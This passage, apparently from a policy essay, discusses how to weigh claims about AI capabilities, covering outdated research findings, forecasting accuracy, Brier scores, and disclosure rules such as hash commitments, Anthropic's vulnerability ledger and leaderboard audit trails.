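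### Doubts that have gone out of date

Claims that AI can't do something deserve the same care. Many were true when researchers published them, but people keep repeating them after the models have changed.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about large language models on 20 newer models, released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to see how much of the original effect was left by September 2026. If a fifth or less remained, they classified the finding as expired.

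| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with multi-turn instructions, some social biases, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own output when they act as judges |

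Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. In one 2023 experiment, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models rarely invented citations, although some still did.

The type of finding matters more than its age. Failures at tasks with a clear right answer often expired, probably because developers can measure them and train against them. Problems of taste and judgement lasted longer. An old report that models can't do arithmetic therefore deserves more doubt than an old report that they flatter their users. The 44% may also be too high for less famous findings, since developers have the most reason to fix widely cited failures. An expired finding can still hold for a particular model, because the classification depends on the overall trend.

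Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the evaluations covered models that were at least a year old. In 2024, the median model was 226 days old in preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 504 days old in journal articles.

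Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, discusses an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper reporting that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner praises the study's design and notes that the paper acknowledges this limitation, but he wouldn't draw sweeping conclusions from it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar case, a study of the ethics of AI therapy that used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

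Bayes' rule applies to these studies just as it does to a company's video. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that today's models still fail at some task, then finds a new paper in which a two-year-old model failed. That result would be 95% likely if today's models still fail and, say, 60% likely if they don't, because the older model could have failed anyway. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so the probability that today's models fail rises to 61%. If the paper had tested a current model, the 60% might be 10% instead, and the same result would raise the probability to 90%.

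### Whether forecasters expected too much or too little

The prior depends partly on how fast the reader thinks AI is improving, and most forecasters have underestimated that pace. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI and other fields. Some were experts in those fields and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's summary of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

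Both groups, however, underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks than either group had predicted. The superforecasters were the furthest off. The three misses are not fully independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. Some of the rise could also have come from leaked questions, though later surprises are harder to explain that way.

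*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's system proved the Navier–Stokes result within about a year. If the experts thought the event had the same chance in each of the 15 years, as long as it hadn't yet happened, their forecast implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

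In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to favour this conclusion, but he counts himself among those who underestimated progress.

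Todd's rule is a reasonable correction for short promises. For Altman's 29-month promise of an AI researcher, it would give a range from March 2028 to January 2033, which is too wide to be much help. The rule is also based on promises of a few months, so it may not work for a promise of more than two years.

Some forecasters have made the opposite error. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI research becoming automated and leading to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in February that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16. The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories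 had already given 75% in February, though they consider that method worse.

A reader setting a prior should therefore give more weight to recent measured trends than to the typical forecast from 2022, without assuming that the boldest forecast is right. Forecasters' past mistakes are weak evidence about any particular product, because general progress can be faster than expected while one company's agent falls far short of what was advertised.

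### Scoring the probabilities

A reader who writes down probabilities can find out whether they lean towards belief or doubt. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Excessive belief and excessive doubt cost the same: 90% for a false claim and 10% for a true one both score 0.81.

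Readers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a reader believes a claim is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound decisive would worsen it to 0.30, and reporting 50% to sound cautious would worsen it to 0.25.

Suppose four readers each judge the same ten claims, of which six turn out to be true.

| Reader | Probabilities | Brier score |
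|---|---|---|
| Believer | 95% for every claim | 0.36 |
| Doubter | 5% for every claim | 0.54 |
| Flat discounter | 60% for every claim | 0.24 |
| Careful reader | 80% for six claims, five of them true, and 30% for four, one of them true | 0.16 |

The flat discounter gets the average right but still does worse than the careful reader, who makes two clear mistakes but can partly tell strong claims from weak ones. The believer beats the doubter only because most of these claims were true. If four had been true instead of six, their scores would have been reversed.

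Ten claims are too few to prove much. Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others. The choice of date also matters. The experts' forecast of 60% for a Millennium problem by 2040 gives them a respectable score of 0.16. If they had answered 6% for the first year, they would have scored 0.88. Asking about several dates shows whether a forecaster was wrong about what AI could do or only about when.

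## Disclosure rules that would make claims more informative

When readers estimate a probability, many of the numbers they have to guess are ones the company already has, such as how many takes it filmed or how many versions of a model it tested. If the company published them, readers wouldn't have to guess. Each rule in the table removes one way a true claim can mislead.

| Rule | Distortion it removes | A case it would have changed |
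|---|---|---|
| Report every variant and attempt | Showing only the best result | Meta's 27 private versions before Llama 4 |
| State the model version, computing budget and tools | Comparing scores from different conditions | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% |
| Register tests before running them | Dropping tests that went badly | Blanks in a launch table |
| Test the released model | Advertising a model that people can't use | o3's 25% on FrontierMath |
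| Disclose funding and access to questions | Hiding a possible advantage | OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems |
| Publish corrections beside the original claim | Changing a score without telling anyone | The edits to the Astra announcement |

If regulators could have only two of these rules, the best choices would probably be the second and fourth, which take little effort to follow and deal with the largest errors. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that test conditions can matter far more than picking the best setting.

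Anthropic's April 2026 post on Mythos Preview is a good example of the first rule because a reader can follow the selection at every stage. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and it took complete control of the target ten times. In another exercise, they gave it 100 known memory flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. The post describes two of those attacks.

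The same post shows why the second rule matters. According to a footnote, the 181 Firefox exploits attacked a copy of one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. They are evidence that the model can complete one stage of a break-in, which is less than many readers would assume from the number alone.

Registration takes more organising, because before running a test the company has to give an outsider the model version, the settings, the number of runs and the result that would count as success. Readers then know that a result should exist, so by Dye's reasoning the company can hide only a very low score. The company could still cheat by running the test privately and registering it only if the result was good. Registration therefore works best with new questions, or with tests that outsiders run.

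### Committing to secret evidence

A company that has found a dangerous software flaw can't publish the details until the flaw is fixed. But it can commit itself to the evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two files with the same string.

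1. The company puts its evidence in a file, such as a description of the flaw and the code that exploits it. If someone might guess the contents, it adds a long random number. Otherwise an attacker could hash likely sentences until one matched.
2. It publishes the hash and a date by which it will publish the file. Outsiders save dated copies of the hash.
3. Once the danger has passed, it publishes the file.
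4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the saved copy. A match proves that the company had this exact file when the hash first appeared.
5. Specialists examine the file to see whether it supports the original claim.

Until the third step, outsiders can't tell from the hash how important the evidence is. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A weak laboratory can publish a hash as easily as a strong one, so the hash alone isn't evidence of strength. The reveal date is more useful, because outsiders will notice if the company misses it.

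A company can also make several commitments and never reveal the ones that turn out badly. It could hash 12 files, each predicting a different month for a competitor's launch, and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, it should keep a public list of all its commitments and promise to reveal the failures too.

Some claims can be proved without revealing the secret behind them. The Linux news site LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 23, 2026* mentions researchers who published proof of a more efficient version of Shor's algorithm, which quantum computers could use to break common encryption, without sharing how they did it. In general, a zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a precise mathematical statement is true without revealing why. Unlike a hash, it establishes something about the content of the secret. It wouldn't help with a vague claim, such as that a model is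 an excellent researcher.

Either method might suit the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. A hash from each company would eventually show what it had in December. Hashes should still be reliable enough for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which use hash functions.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

In April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of 15 reports and exploits involving web browsers, operating systems and other software. They promised to reveal each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Outsiders didn't know when Anthropic had reported each flaw, so they couldn't tell when each file was due. And 15 files, even if all were genuine, could not establish a claim about thousands of flaws. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained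 that Anthropic was still withholding details and saying "trust us".

By then Anthropic had begun a much larger list, which contained 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The hashes were for findings that several Claude models had made and Anthropic had reported or planned to report. It had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, who had fixed at least 629. These counts don't show how many findings came from Mythos Preview.

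In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If the company withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a mark beside it. Outsiders can therefore count withdrawals, which makes it harder to drop a failure quietly. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell whether it was a false alarm, a known flaw or an entry that Anthropic had edited and hashed again.

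Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the hash. If it dated a finding to June but first listed the hash in late August, the hash would prove only that Anthropic had the finding by late August. Readers would have to trust Anthropic's records for the June date.

The list also made outside checks possible. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found in June that ten findings had passed the company's 90-day deadline without being revealed. The list also omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April, though the company had added it by November. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity later counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones, although the dashboard listed 421 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software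 flaws, but anyone could repeat these counts from Anthropic's pages.

Revealed findings also let outsiders judge importance. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. Anthropic's own comparison shows closer agreement, with the security firms that Anthropic hired giving exactly the same rating as Claude 88% of the time. That figure is high mainly because Claude and the firms both rated most findings "high". Agreement was lower on the 302 findings that Claude called critical, where the firms agreed on 170, or 56%.

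Anthropic has followed the rule about corrections fairly well. In November it lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates and explained the change on the same site. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens the target for sharing details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027. The company keeps the right to extend its deadlines, so the list will be most convincing if it includes a reason for each extension.

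### What existing rules cover

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should publish safety frameworks explaining how they will test for and limit severe risks. These frameworks are useful to regulators, but they don't show customers whether a coding score came from the model on sale.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who checks | Does it cover promotional claims? |
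|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed reporting of chemical and biological tests | Any outsider, but companies adopt it voluntarily | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Technical documentation, plus risk reports for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report with each new model | The state's attorney general | Only false statements about catastrophic risk |
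| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, and quick reports of safety incidents | State officials | Little beyond safety statements |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Transparency reports and independent audits | Independent verifiers | Its focus is safety |

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts, asks for the most useful detail. It asks for the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, the number of runs, the margin of error and the results under other conditions. It also asks what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered that result beforehand. If an answer would help someone build a weapon, the company can give it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the public report.

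One of its examples shows how easily readers can miss a change in test conditions. When OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant nobody could fairly compare o3's result with scores on the original version.

A company could get full marks under STREAM for describing a poor test perfectly, because the standard covers only the quality of the report. It also covers only one kind of danger so far, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend to cybersecurity. Outsiders can apply it without the company's cooperation. For example, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied it to three reports that companies had written before the standard existed.

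Most of these questions would work equally well for the table of scores published at a model's launch. A company usually wants a high score in an advertisement like this but a low one in a test for dangerous abilities, so readers need to know whether it gave the model unusual help in the advertisement and enough help in the safety test.

Current disclosure rules barely cover the benchmark tables that companies publish when they launch a model. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the full risk report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. SB 53 requires public reports and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It could apply to a company that invented a catastrophic danger for publicity, but not to one that published the best of 27 leaderboard scores. In the second case, customers have to rely on ordinary advertising and securities law.

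A model's safety document and its publicity can contain different claims. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the critical blog flyingpenguin, points out that the claim of "thousands" of software flaws appeared in Anthropic's launch posts. The 244-page system card for Mythos Preview gave no such count. A disclosure rule that covered only the system card would have missed the number that made the news.

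The main proposal in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that included a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called its safety rules the best federal proposal so far but thought the block on state laws would make the draft harmful overall. On 23 July, the draft's sponsors introduced the part about oversight of advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It had not become law by early December.

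Capitol Releases quotes supporters of the bill who want "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition could make auditors faster and cheaper, but it would also let companies shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings. That risk would be smaller if a public body assigned the auditors, or if companies had to publish every audit they commissioned.

### Audit trails for leaderboards

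A leaderboard could also disclose how sound its tasks are. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with its scores. The trail would describe how people checked the tasks, which hidden requirements they found, and what they did about leaked answers. If some tasks were sounder than others, the leaderboard would give a separate score for the sounder ones.

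Ganhotra's best example is SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for the faulty SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, but it didn't publish which ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 300 of them broken, and a model passes 800. Depending on how many broken tasks it passed, the model could have passed anywhere from 500 to all 700 of the sound ones, a score of 71% to 100%. With a list of the broken tasks, anyone who had the model's result on each task could calculate the exact score.

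Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose how it chose or checked the tasks. An audit trail would help, though outsiders would still need access to some of the tasks to verify it.

Publishing all the questions would spoil the test, since companies could train on them. Publishing a random sample would give outsiders most of the benefit. If 5% of a benchmark's 500 questions were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one of them about 93% of the time. The organiser could publish the sample, stop using those questions for scores, and let trusted auditors see the rest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes safety tests that use similar methods, including a public practice set, a private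 official set and records that authorised auditors can review. A hash of the private questions would show that nobody had changed them between two models' tests.

An audit trail is useful only if people see it. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Most distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show costs. Eight people at or near one university can't represent all users, but their answers suggest that the most important facts should appear beside the score, where busy readers will notice them.

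### What mandatory disclosure would cost

Paperwork burdens small companies more than large ones. If a full report cost $200,000 (an invented figure), that would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 10% for one earning $2 million. The Great American AI Act draft therefore required public frameworks only from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to ArcaMax. That threshold is sensible for expensive safety tests, but for promotional claims it would exempt companies like DoNotPay, one of the few that regulators have punished. A better rule would let small companies run as few tests as they like, but require them to state the conditions of any result they advertise.

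Disclosure can also help competitors. The computing budget behind a score may reveal how efficient a model is, and a description of the harness may let competitors copy it. STREAM's solution of giving the sensitive details to an independent body would work here too, just as confidential reports to defenders work in Ding's model. The public would see less detail, and the body would need enough expertise and freedom to object.

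A duty to publish results may lead companies to run fewer tests. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of a good result, worth 5 to the company, and a 40% chance of a bad one, which loses the company 10 if published. A company that can hide a bad result expects to gain 3 (0.6 × 5), so it runs the test. If it must publish either result, it expects to lose 1 (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10), so it doesn't. Then nobody, including the company, learns about any weakness the test would have found. For serious dangers, regulators should therefore require companies to run the test and publish the result. For ordinary abilities, outsiders can test the released model.

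Companies also put more effort into whatever they have to report. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the gain was real, but OpenAI acknowledged evidence that models had memorised tasks. A law that named particular benchmarks would encourage companies to train for them and neglect everything else. A safer law would specify what a company must disclose about any test it advertises, and let independent testers keep changing the questions.

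### A minimum disclosure form

A company could put a short form directly below a claim with little effort. This one covers the oldest flaw reported in Anthropic's April announcement, using details that Carlini and colleagues published.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that could crash computers running OpenBSD |
| 2. Model | Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations; no version number |
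| 3. Tools and human help | Anthropic's coding agent, with the source code and a working copy of the software but no internet access; no human help after the first prompt |
| 4. Attempts | About 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings; number of runs that found nothing not given |
| 5. Cost | Under $20,000 for all the runs; under $50 for the successful one |
| 6. Selection | The most serious OpenBSD flaw, and one of three that Anthropic chose to explain in detail |
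| 7. Exposure | Nobody had reported the flaw, so the model could not have memorised it |
| 8. Testers and their interests | Anthropic built the model and ran the search |
| 9. Withheld evidence | None needed to check this flaw; 15 hashes for reports and exploits involving others |
| 10. Corrections | None to this claim; Anthropic updated the list of authors on 9 April |

Anthropic had already published all but two of the details on the form, so an employee could have completed it in perhaps an hour. One missing detail, the version number, would let later testers know whether they had the same model, which became a problem when the British institute received a stronger one. The other, the number of runs that found nothing, would help other software projects estimate how much searching to pay for.
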